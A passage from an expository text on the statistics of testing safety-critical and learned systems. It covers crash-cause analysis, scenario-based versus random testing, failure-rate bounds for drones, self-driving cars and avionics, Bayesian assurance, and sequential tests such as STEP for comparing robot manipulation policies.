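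*Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) looks for the objects responsible for a crash. A simulated car drives along a track with 10 to 14 obstacles until it hits one. An explanation is a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on its own but would not if any one of them were removed. One crash can have several explanations. With 14 obstacles there are 16,384 subsets to check, so the search needs a good starting guess.

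Their guess comes from moving obstacles about at random and recording how small a change prevents the original crash. If $d$ is the smallest such change that involves a given obstacle, its responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{1+d}.$$

Removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented one crash, so an older method that only removes obstacles ranked all five equally. The new method scored them 0.90, 0.66, 0.55, 0.38 and 0.36, and the three highest-scoring obstacles formed the explanation. A score of 0.90 corresponds to a shift of about 0.11 in the paper's units, and 0.36 to a shift of about 1.8.

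Yaacov and colleagues tested the method on 100 crashes for each of 15 types of track, in two driving simulators. Ranking obstacles by distance consistently led to an explanation in fewer simulations than ranking them by removal. The method assumes that a run depends only on the obstacles. In a simulator with varying results, a crash that disappears after an obstacle is moved might have disappeared anyway, so the method would need repeated runs like those of Valle and colleagues. An engineer can use an explanation to choose which layout to study or add to the training data, but can't learn from it why the neural network steered into the obstacles.

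### What such tests prove

Developers of self-driving cars favour scenario-based testing, in which they divide driving into categories, such as merging traffic or a child near the road, and deliberately test each one. The alternative, mile-based testing, samples conditions as they arise in ordinary driving. Zhao and colleagues show that scenario-based testing may not make a car safer than mile-based testing does for the same effort.

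They consider a system with one fault, which causes a failure with probability $q$ in ordinary use. If testing reveals the fault, the developers remove it completely. After $t$ trials drawn at random from use, the expected failure rate is

$$q(1-q)^t .$$

With scenario-based testing, let $t_i$ be the number of trials in category $i$ and $d_i$ the probability that one of them reveals the fault. The expected failure rate is then

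$$q\prod_i (1-d_i)^{t_i}.$$

Suppose a drone has a fault that causes one failure in 1,000 landings, and the team can fly 1,000 test landings. The team can draw them at random from ordinary use or fly 50 in each of 20 categories, which is scenario-based testing. If the fault is equally easy to find in every category, scenario-based testing is better only if its trials reveal the fault more often than ordinary use does. If the fault occurs in only one category, which method is better depends on how common that category is.

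| Share of use in the faulty category | Expected failures per million landings, random trials | Expected failures per million landings, equal trials per category |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 368 | 5 |
| 5% | 368 | 364 |
| 20% | 368 | 778 |

In the rare category, one landing in ten fails, and 50 trials almost certainly reveal the fault. In the common category, only one in 200 fails, and 50 trials usually miss it, while random sampling puts about 200 trials there. With $n$ categories and equal numbers of trials, the break-even share is about $1/n$. Deliberate testing therefore does not always reduce risk more than random sampling. Searching can still be worthwhile, because better search methods raise the probability of detection within a category.

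The faults that a search uncovers may also be as rare as most of those in the IBM study. If a drone fails once in 1,000 landings, correcting ten faults that each cause one failure in 10 million landings removes a thousandth of the risk. If a train must fail less than once in a million trials, ten faults that rare are enough to make it miss the requirement. The value of finding rare faults therefore depends on how safe the system already is and how safe it has to be.

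Defenders of directed testing can reply that it was never meant to measure risk. Software engineers distinguish debug testing, which is done to find and correct faults, from acceptance testing, which is done to decide whether a product is good enough to release. Zhao and colleagues accept this distinction and place scenario-based testing closer to debug testing and mile-based testing closer to acceptance testing. A debug test with full coverage is still not an acceptance test, because two drones can both pass every trial in a covering array and have very different failure rates.

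Random trials also reveal faults, sometimes more efficiently than directed ones, and a tester who knows how often each chosen scenario occurs in use can weight the results to estimate a failure rate. But neither kind of testing replaces the other, and developers who cite the number of scenarios passed as proof of safety are treating a test designed to find faults as if it were an acceptance test.

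The distinction matters more for learned components, because the calculation assumes that a repair introduces no new faults, and retraining can introduce them. If a team retrains the helipad detector on the 25 failures from its search, later success in those 25 cases is weak evidence that the failure rate has fallen, because they are now training data. To find out, the team has to fly the retrained drone in new landings drawn from its operational profile.

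## How many trials support a claim about a failure rate

Suppose the team flies the retrained drone through 50 new landings, drawn at random from its operational profile, and none fails. The true failure rate is almost certainly above zero, so the team needs to calculate how high it could be. The same calculation in reverse gives the number of landings needed to support a particular claim about the failure rate.

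### Trials without a failure

The calculation that gave a bound of 26 percent after ten clean landings works for any number $n$. Setting $(1-\theta)^n$ equal to 0.05 gives the 95 percent upper bound:

$$\theta_U = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The bound is 13.9 percent after 20 clean landings and 5.8 percent after 50. Solving for $n$ gives the number of clean landings that a claim requires:

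$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\theta)}.$$

To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the team has to fly 2,995 landings without a failure. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about ten times as many. Raising the confidence to 99 percent for the 1 in 1,000 claim has a smaller effect, increasing the number to 4,603.

### Trials with some failures

If $k$ of the $n$ landings fail, the upper bound is the rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would have had only a 5 percent chance:

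$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\theta_U^{\,i}(1-\theta_U)^{n-i}=0.05 .$$

For 50 landings, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5.8 percent with no failures, 9.1 percent with one, and 12.1 percent with two. Statisticians call this bound exact because it uses the binomial distribution directly. The common approximation, which adds a multiple of the standard error to the observed rate, is unreliable when failures are few. With no failures in 50 landings, the observed rate and its estimated standard error are both zero, so the approximation gives an upper bound of zero.

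When failures are rare, the bound is close to a constant divided by $n$. The constant is 3.0 for no failures, 4.7 for one, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. A single failure therefore raises the number of landings needed to support a given claim by nearly 60 percent.

### The customer's risk and the developer's risk

If a customer accepts any drone that makes 2,995 clean landings, a drone with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5 percent chance of passing, and a worse drone has a smaller chance. Engineers call this the consumer's risk. The developer faces the producer's risk, which is the chance that a good drone will fail the test.

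The developer's risk in this test is large. A drone that fails on average once in 2,000 landings, half the allowed rate, has only a 22 percent chance ($0.9995^{2995}$) of completing 2,995 landings without a failure, so it fails the test 78 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, the drone would need a failure rate about 1/58 of the allowed rate.

Plans that allow some failures are fairer to the developer but need more trials. Each plan in the table keeps the customer's risk at 5 percent for a drone that fails once in 1,000 landings.

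| Failures allowed | Landings needed | Chance of passing if twice as good as required | Chance of passing if ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 46% | 99% |
| 12 | about 19,440 | 82% | over 99.9% |

A developer who expects the drone to fail a tenth as often as the requirement allows should probably choose the plan that allows one failure. If the drone fails half as often as the requirement allows, the developer needs more than six times as many landings as in the plan that allows no failures for a reasonable chance of passing.

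The team has to choose the plan before testing starts. Suppose it begins with the zero-failure plan, sees one failure, and then continues to 4,742 landings under the one-failure plan. A drone that fails once in 1,000 landings then has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5 to 7.6 percent.

### Where required rates come from

A limit of 1 in 1,000 should come from an analysis of the harm that failures cause. Suppose an operator will make a million landings a year, will tolerate one injury a year, and expects one in every 1,000 failed landings to injure someone. It can then accept 1,000 failed landings a year, which is 1 in every 1,000 landings. The limit is only as reliable as the estimate of how often a failed landing injures someone, which the operator needs to justify with separate evidence.

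The best-known limit in aviation is one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows why this limit is not too strict. Across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a 30-year life, it allows about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure, a figure that implies about 3,300 flying hours per aircraft per year. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, so the total risk is higher.

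Other industries have set equally strict limits. Littlewood and Strigini cite a processor for urban trains that had to fail less than once in $10^{12}$ hours. Nuclear protection systems act only when a reactor is in trouble, so their limits are set per demand. A later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), reports that the limit for these systems tightened from one failure in $10^7$ demands at Britain's Sizewell B reactor to one in $10^9$ for a proposed new design.

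For systems that replace people, the natural benchmark is human performance. A surgical robot could be only moderately reliable and still reduce the present risk, because human surgeons make mistakes fairly often. For self-driving cars, the usual benchmark is the human crash record.

### How many miles a self-driving car must drive

If failures follow a Poisson distribution, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate per mile is about $3/m$ after $m$ miles without a failure. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research institute RAND, applied this bound to US road deaths, which occurred at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet of self-driving cars would need to drive $3.0/(1.09\times10^{-8})$, or 275 million, miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years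 to cover that distance.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it takes to measure a failure rate to within 20 percent, and how many it takes to show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers if their true failure rate is 20 percent lower.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without a failure to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
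| Miles to measure that rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last two rows are much larger because they depend on counting failures. Measuring a rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 failures, whatever the rate is. If the cars' death rate were only 5 percent lower than that of human drivers, showing the difference would take 215 billion miles.

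Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015 without a fatal crash. The upper bound on their fatality rate from that record is 230 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate, so the record provided almost no evidence about fatal crashes. The cars had been in 11 crashes of any kind, which was enough to begin studying their overall crash rate.

These figures are, if anything, too low. Kalra and Paddock treated the human rates as known, but many minor crashes go unreported, and the death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The calculation also treats deaths as independent, although one crash can kill several people. Counting fatal crashes instead of deaths would avoid this problem.

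Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove safety before release by test driving alone. Their conclusion is convincing for deaths but less so for crashes, because a fleet could drive 1.6 million miles in a month, and miles driven later in commercial service add far more evidence than a test programme can.

### Rates of one in a billion

Flight control requires much more testing. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a $10^{-9}$ probability of failure in a ten-hour flight, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of $10^{10}$ hours. The first failure would take over a million years to appear, on average, when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. A zero-failure test at 95 percent confidence takes three times as long.

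Faster testing helps only when a computer can test inputs more quickly than the system receives them in use. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated that a system that receives one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing to reach the same level if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that rate would take at least as long as real flight.

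Hardware designers get around this problem with redundancy. If three components vote and each fails independently with probability $10^{-6}$ per use, the probability that two fail together is only about $3\times10^{-12}$. Testers can then measure each component separately and calculate the failure rate of the whole system. This calculation assumes independent failures, but software teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 separately written versions of one program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

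Testing can't easily settle whether rare failures are independent. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, they should fail together once in $10^{10}$ hours. Even if the true rate of joint failure is a thousand times as high, once in $10^7$ hours, a 100-year test has a 92 percent chance of showing none. The same concern applies to two helipad detectors trained on similar photographs, since low sun might make both fail.

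Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about very low rates by a different route. If an observer starts with no useful knowledge and watches a program run for $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours without one is

$$R(t)=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

For $t=t_0$, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. To give a program even odds of surviving another billion hours, an observer must already have seen it run for a billion hours without a failure.

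Later writers often cited the 1993 paper for the claim that nobody could demonstrate a failure rate below about one in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini replied in 2011 that they had proposed no such fixed limit. The lowest rate that can be demonstrated depends on the system, the budget and the other evidence, and cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible. In such tests, doubts about the simulator and the program that judges each run become more important than the number of runs. If the program misses a random 10 percent of failures, 3,328 clean landings are needed instead of 2,995. If it always misses one kind of failure, adding more landings cannot make up for that.

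Because of these limits, some engineers reject numerical claims about design faults as an invitation to self-deception. Others argue that regulators are right to certify software on the quality of its development, since nobody can demonstrate a rate of $10^{-9}$. Littlewood and Strigini disagree with both groups. They argue that careful development does not establish any particular failure rate, and that a calculation showing weak grounds for confidence helps people decide whether to deploy the system. A regulator can then openly accept more risk, refuse approval, or approve a less demanding use first.

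### Bayesian estimates

A team usually knows more about its drone than the results of one test. A Bayesian estimate can include this knowledge. The team expresses what it believes about $\theta$ before the test as a probability distribution, called the prior. It then multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed results for each value of $\theta$, and rescales the product so that the total probability is one. The result is the posterior, which describes what the team should believe about $\theta$ after the test.

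A convenient family of priors has a density proportional to $(1-\theta)^m$. Such a prior has the same effect as $m$ imaginary clean landings. After $n$ real ones, the probability that the failure rate is at most $c$ is

$$P(\theta\le c)=1-(1-c)^{m+n+1}.$$

Suppose two analysts see the same 50 clean landings and want to know whether the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. One sets $m=0$, which treats every failure rate from zero to one as equally likely. The other trusts the developer a great deal and sets $m=2{,}944$.

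| | Before the test | After 50 clean landings |
|---|---|---|
| First analyst, $m=0$ | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Second analyst, $m=2{,}944$ | 94.7% | 95.0% |

The second analyst can report a 95 percent probability that the drone meets the requirement, but the landings added only 0.3 percentage points to the prior probability. A reader who sees only the final figure cannot tell how little the test contributed, so a Bayesian safety claim should always include the probability before the test.

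Littlewood and Strigini show that very strict claims nearly always depend on the prior in this way. An observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million hours without failure must start with roughly that belief. The observer needs evidence for it, and a developer's record is weaker evidence than it looks. If a method has produced $n$ successful products in $n$ attempts, and the observer starts with no other knowledge, the probability that the next one succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes in ten attempts, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. This calculation also assumes that someone has verified the earlier successes and that the new product is similar to the old ones.

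### The worst prior that fits the evidence

Few people can justify a complete distribution for $\theta$, but an assessor might be able to justify one or two statements about it. Conservative Bayesian inference gives the lowest posterior confidence that results from any prior consistent with those statements.

Suppose that independent reviews and earlier tests make an assessor 90 percent confident that the drone meets its design target of one failure in 10,000 landings. The customer requires 1 in 1,000. With $a$ as the assessor's prior confidence, the lowest confidence in the customer's requirement after $n$ clean landings is

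$$\frac{a\,(1-\theta_{\text{target}})^n}{a\,(1-\theta_{\text{target}})^n+(1-a)\,(1-\theta_{\text{limit}})^n}.$$

The worst prior makes drones that meet the target as hard to tell from unacceptable ones as the assessor's statement allows. It puts all of the 90 percent exactly at the target, where a drone that meets it is least likely to land cleanly, and the other 10 percent just above the limit, where an unacceptable drone is most likely to do so.

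In this example, 830 clean landings raise the lowest confidence to 95 percent, compared with 2,995 without any prior. If the assessor starts out only 50 percent confident instead of 90, it takes 3,270. Earlier evidence can therefore reduce the number of landings needed, but not if it is weak. The assessor still has to justify the 90 percent, and the method does not correct for overconfidence.

### Logs that omit the type of failure

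In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found another weakness in the method. They studied a self-driving car's safety monitor, which either allows the car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous movement (a false negative). Many logs record that a failure occurred but not which kind.

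The type can be hard to establish. If the monitor brakes and the car stays safe, the braking may still have been unnecessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, using the recorded speeds and distances and a model of how other drivers would have reacted.

Salako and Muhammad compared assessors with and without this information. Each assessor was 90 percent confident beforehand that the monitor failed at most 1.09 times in $10^{10}$ classifications, where a classification is one decision to allow or intervene. Each wanted 95 percent confidence in a stated upper limit on its failure rate. If the monitor didn't fail, all the assessors needed the same number of classifications to reach that confidence.

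In the paper's main example, the monitor made about $9\times10^{11}$ correct classifications, which would take 2,900 years at ten per second. It then failed once, and the assessors' confidence fell below 95 percent. The number of further correct classifications needed to bring it back to 95 percent depended on what the assessors knew.

| Type of failure recorded? | What the assessor can justify beforehand | Further clean classifications needed |
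|---|---|---|
| No | A minimum failure probability | about $10^{10}$ |
| Yes | A minimum for each type of failure | about $10^{13}$ |
| Yes | A minimum for all failures together only | No number is enough |

Suppose the failure was a false negative. In the last row, the assessor's statements allow the possibility that every monitor good enough to meet the target produces only false positives. If so, one false negative proves that this monitor does not meet the target, and no later success can change that. In the middle row, a monitor that meets the target must produce each type of error at least once in $10^{15}$ classifications. A false negative from such a monitor is possible but extremely unlikely, so only a very long run without failures can outweigh one.

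An assessor who knows only that something failed cannot draw either conclusion, and confidence recovers about a thousand times faster than in the middle row. Missing detail can therefore make a safety claim look stronger even when the assessor uses the most cautious prior available, because the guarantee of caution covers only the evidence used in the calculation.

The size of the gap depends on the case. If the monitor had made only $10^{10}$ correct classifications before it failed, the paper's formulas would give a roughly threefold gap. Salako and Muhammad describe their targets as illustrative and do not convert them to crashes per mile. The thousandfold figure therefore shows how large the error can be, but we can infer little from it about the error in a typical safety case.

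They also suggest a remedy for logs that don't record the type of each failure. If a log contains two such failures, the assessor repeats the calculation for two false positives, for one of each type, and for two false negatives, then reports the lowest confidence of the three. This result is conservative, but it will be zero if the assessor knows only a minimum for the total number of failures.

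### Planning a test from California's road data

Bayesian methods can also help a team decide how large a test should be. California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their mileage and their disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over after the system detects a fault. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used reports from December 2017 to November 2019, mainly Waymo's, to plan a further test.

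They assumed 210 miles of driving per car per day. A rate of 0.016 disengagements per vehicle-day, or one in about 13,000 miles, was unacceptable to the customer, and a rate of 0.013, or one in about 16,000 miles, was good enough for the developer. They used the two years of data as the prior and searched for plans that kept the customer's risk at or below 8.6 percent. The last column of the table is a check calculated from the Poisson distribution, without the prior.

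| Disengagements allowed | Vehicle-days | Developer's risk | Chance of passing | Chance of passing at exactly 0.016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 687 | 18.2% | 64% | 46% |
| 15 | 965 | 13.8% | 71% | 52% |
| 21 | 1,302 | 9.9% | 76% | 57% |
| 50 | 2,833 | under 2% | over 90% | 78% |

The last column is consistent with the 8.6 percent because Zheng and colleagues define the customer's risk as the probability that a fleet is unacceptable, given that it has passed. The historical data had already made an unacceptable rate unlikely, so most fleets that pass are good even if the test rejects few of the bad ones. Zheng and colleagues likewise define the developer's risk as the probability that a fleet was good enough, given that it failed.

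The plans are reasonable if the cars in the new test are the same as those in the historical record. They offer little protection to a customer who doubts this, and the plan with the longest test offers the least. A fleet would need about 10,000 vehicle-days to distinguish 0.016 from 0.013 on the new results alone, with a 5 percent risk for the customer and 20 percent for the developer.

Zheng and colleagues also planned tests for cars whose disengagement rate changes as the developer improves them. One plan, with five cars and somewhat different limits, takes 157 days and allows 11 disengagements, with a customer's risk of 12.6 percent and a developer's risk of 14.4 percent. Both risks concern the average disengagement rate over two years, which is longer than the test, so they depend on the earlier trend continuing. Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of danger, because most do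 not precede a crash and a car can crash without one.

### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that the failure rate stays constant, that trials are independent and that the software does not change.

The 2,995 landings without a failure support a failure rate limit of 1 in 1,000 only for the mix of conditions tested. Suppose a drone just meets that limit when a tenth of its landings are at night, and all its failures happen at night. If the operator changes the schedule so that half of all landings are at night, the failure rate rises to 1 in 200.

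Dependence between trials increases the number needed. With the design effect of 2.9 from the airfield example, the team needs roughly 8,700 landings without a failure instead of 2,995. The correlation is hard to estimate from a test with no failures, so the team has to take it from earlier tests or measure it with a response such as miss distance.

Salako and Muhammad examined the case where an assessor is not certain that trials are independent. They let the probability of each outcome depend on the previous outcome. As clean classifications accumulate, the lowest justifiable confidence first rises, then falls towards zero. An unreliable monitor can produce a long clean run if easy conditions persist, so after a certain point the run is better evidence of easy conditions than of a good monitor. Spreading the trials over many days also helps with this, provided the conditions vary.

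Changing the software is the most common breach, because developers normally repair a failure when they find it. The repaired system is a new one, so the earlier failure-free landings do not count towards the 2,995 it needs without some further argument. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make a system worse by any amount, and the direct way to rule this out is another long run without failures.

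Reliability growth models extrapolate the improvement seen over a program's whole history of failures and repairs. They work for modest targets, but further testing brings diminishing returns because the most frequent faults appear first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. When Butler and Finelli extended the trend from another program to aircraft levels of reliability, the model implied that 23 faults would have to be removed and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

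Frequent retraining therefore limits how low a failure rate a developer can demonstrate. A developer who retrains a helipad detector every month and flies 500 landings between versions cannot show a failure rate below 0.6 percent for any version from those landings alone. Salako and Muhammad cite extensions of conservative Bayesian inference that carry evidence from one version to the next, if the assessor can justify confidence that the change was an improvement. That confidence is harder to justify for a retrained component.

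## Comparing two systems and deciding when to stop

A developer who has retrained a system often wants to know whether the new version is better than the old one, which is a narrower question than how often it fails. Research on robot manipulation, in which robot arms grasp, fold and assemble objects, depends on such comparisons. Roboticists call the learned component that turns camera images into movements a policy. Each trial takes human time because someone has to put the objects back before the next one. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) gives 10 to 60 trials as the usual range.

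### Fourteen successes against ten

Suppose a new policy folds a towel in 14 of 20 trials and the old one in 10 of 20. If the two were equally good, a split of the 24 successes at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in three (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.33). The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from the new policy being about 10 percentage points worse to 45 points better, so these trials give little basis for choosing between them.

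If the true success rates were 50 and 70 percent, the team would need about 93 trials of each policy to detect the difference with 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level. Smaller differences take far more trials to detect, and if the rates were 60 and 70 percent, the team would need about 356 of each policy for the same power and significance level.

### A fair protocol

More trials do not make a comparison fair if the two policies face different conditions. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, tested two shirt-folding policies from the same five starting positions of the shirt. The policies succeeded in 72 and 80 percent of trials. Both always succeeded from three of the positions and mostly failed from a fourth. A team that happened to give one policy more of the easy positions would have measured a large difference that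 came from the positions rather than the policies.

Test conditions can also change over time. After someone reorganised the laboratory, the first policy failed all eight trials from positions where it had earlier succeeded in 13 of 20. If the reorganisation had made no difference, a drop this large would occur by chance in about two of every thousand such tests. Had the team tested the first policy only before the reorganisation and a new policy only after it, they would have blamed the new policy for the drop.

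Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the evaluator restore the same starting positions for every policy, using marks on the table or a photograph laid over the live camera image. They also recommend alternating between policies within one session, so that changes in light or wear affect them all. The evaluator should not know which policy is running, and should not have recorded the demonstrations that trained it, since people who work closely with a robot learn how to set up scenes in which it is likely to succeed.

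The success criterion also has to be written down beforehand. Three of the paper's authors watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called the trial a failure and one called it a success. An evaluator who knows which policy is new can unintentionally favour it when making such calls.

### Analysing matched trials

Matching the starting positions also makes the comparison more precise. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) models a policy's score from one starting position as its average, plus the easiness of that position, plus noise. Both policies share the easiness, so it cancels when the analyst subtracts one score from the other. With $K$ positions, the variance of the estimated difference is

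$$V_{\text{unmatched}}=\frac{2(\sigma_{\text{start}}^2+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2)}{K},\qquad V_{\text{matched}}=\frac{2\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{K}.$$

If $\sigma_{\text{start}}^2$ is 0.09 and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ is 0.15, matching reduces the standard error with 20 positions from 15.5 to 12.2 percentage points. Without matching, the team would need 32 positions per policy for the same precision.

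For successes and failures, the usual analysis is McNemar's test. It ignores the positions where both policies succeed or both fail, because these do not favour either one. Let $b$ be the number of positions where only the new policy succeeds and $c$ the number where only the old one does. If the policies are equally good, each disagreement is like the toss of a fair coin, and the two-sided p-value is

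$$p=2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{b+c}.$$

*When One Step Is Enough* (2026) uses this exact form when there are fewer than 25 disagreements. If the new policy has 14 successes and the old one has 10, then at best the new policy succeeded wherever the old one did and in four more cases, so $b=4$, $c=0$ and $p=0.125$. With seven wins and three losses, the p-value is 0.34. No arrangement of the outcomes makes 14 against 10 significant at the 5 percent level, because even with no losses the new policy would need at least six wins.

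The number of trials needed therefore depends on how often the policies disagree. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference. That figure fits policies that disagree on 30 percent of starts. If they disagreed on half of the starts, as unrelated policies with success rates of 50 and 70 percent would, the team would need 96 pairs, and matching would not reduce the number of trials.

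Repeated trials from one starting position do not count as separate pairs because their results are not independent. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) handles this well in a blinded study of five policies. Each policy ran three times on each of 28 matched layouts, for 420 trials in all, and the operator saw only an anonymous label for each policy. The analysis averaged each policy's three trials on a layout before comparing policies, which gave 28 comparisons for each pair of policies instead of 84.

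### Looking at the results as they arrive

If an evaluator tests for significance every few trials and stops at the first significant result, the false-alarm rate rises, because each look at the data is another chance of a false positive. The table shows the probability of at least one significant result when the two systems are identical, for normally distributed measurements and equally spaced looks, each tested at the 5 percent level.

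| Number of looks | Probability of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

The false positive rate for ten looks is almost four times the stated 5 percent. It is lower than the 40 percent for ten independent tests because each look includes all the earlier data. An evaluator who never stopped looking would be certain to get a significant result eventually. Adding 20 trials because the first 20 were "almost significant" also raises the false positive rate, though by less.

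Fixing the number of trials beforehand solves the problem but can waste trials. If the new policy succeeds in its first 12 trials and the old one fails in its first 12, a team that planned 50 trials of each has little reason to run the remaining 76.

### Wald's sequential test

A sequential test lets the evaluator look after every trial, because its stopping rule takes the repeated looks into account. Abraham Wald developed the best-known one, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. It compares two specific hypotheses. After each trial, the evaluator updates the ratio of the probability of the data under the second hypothesis to their probability under the first. With a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ and a miss rate of $\beta$, the test continues as long as

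$$\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}<\frac{P(\text{data}\mid H_1)}{P(\text{data}\mid H_0)}<\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}.$$

Suppose the team counts only the starting positions where the policies disagree. Under $H_0$ the new policy wins half of these disagreements, and under $H_1$ it wins three quarters. Each win multiplies the likelihood ratio by $0.75/0.5=1.5$, and each loss multiplies it by $0.25/0.5=0.5$. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.2$, the limits are 0.21 and 16. Seven straight wins bring the ratio to 17, which ends the test in favour of the new policy. Three straight losses bring it to 0.125, and the team stops and accepts $H_0$.

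By Wald's approximate formulas, the test needs about 15 disagreements on average if $H_1$ is true and about 9 if $H_0$ is true. A test with a fixed sample size and the same error rates needs 23. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average under either hypothesis.

The proof covers only the two hypotheses named in advance. If the new policy's true win rate in disagreements is 60 percent, it is better than the old one, but the test will give the wrong answer about three times in four. The test also has no fixed maximum length. Because it stops on a favourable run, the observed difference exaggerates the true one. For example, after seven straight wins, the estimated share of wins is 100 percent.

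### STEP

Snyder and colleagues at Toyota Research Institute and Princeton University designed STEP, a sequential test for small robot experiments. The evaluator chooses a significance level and a maximum number of trials per policy, $N_{\max}$, but does not have to guess the success rates.

After $n$ trials of each policy, $n$ and the two success counts summarise the data. For each $n$, the possible pairs of counts form a grid. A computer divides this grid in advance into three regions: stop and declare the new policy better, stop and declare it worse, or continue. During the test, the evaluator only has to look up which region contains the current counts.

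The stopping regions are chosen so that the probability of having wrongly declared an improvement by trial $n$ does not exceed $n\alpha/N_{\max}$. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $N_{\max}=50$, the limit is 0.5 percent after five trials and 5 percent after fifty. The computer calculates how likely each pair of counts would be if the policies were equally good, for many possible values of their shared success rate. It then makes the stopping region as large as possible while staying within the limit for all of those values.

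For example, after five trials each, two equally good policies have at most a 0.1 percent chance of reaching five successes against none, so stopping there uses little of the allowed chance of a false positive. They can have a 6 percent chance of reaching three successes against one, so stopping there would exceed the limit. The limit holds even for the least favourable success rate, so testers don't need to know the true one. In simulations by Snyder and colleagues, STEP stayed within the limit, while Barnard's test, which is designed for a fixed number of trials, exceeded it when they ran it repeatedly as the data arrived.

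They then applied STEP to recorded trials to see when it would have stopped.

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials run per policy | STEP's stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, early and late stages of training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Carrot on a plate, more and less clutter | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision |
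| Carrot on a plate, two published policies | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |

These were all physical experiments. In the last two, Snyder and colleagues estimate that a decision would take a maximum of about 500 trials per policy if the observed rates were the true ones. Setting a high maximum adds few trials when the difference is large. With $N_{\max}=500$, STEP would have stopped the towel comparison after 23 trials instead of 19.

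The paper's reported reduction of up to 32 percent in trials is relative to other sequential tests, not to tests of fixed size. It matches a simulated comparison of two policies on three tasks, where STEP needed 392 trials per policy and the slower of the other two sequential tests needed 578. In the towel and spill experiments, all three sequential tests stopped at about the same point. Most of the reduction on physical robots therefore comes from using any sequential test, and STEP's advantage over the other two appears mainly in close comparisons.

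Its guarantee also assumes that trials are independent draws from the conditions of interest. The towel experiment ran ten trials from each of five starting positions, so the result is better supported for those positions than for towels in general.

### Scores finer than success or failure

A robot that sets most of a breakfast table before dropping a cup has done better than one that never moves, but both trials count as failures. In 2026 Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Success*, published a sequential test, N-SCORE, that accepts any score between 0 and 1. The evidence that the new policy is better starts at $X_0=1$. If the new policy scores $r_1$ and the old one $r_0$ in the next pair of trials, it becomes

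$$X_{n+1}=\left[1+\xi_n(r_1-r_0)\right]X_n .$$

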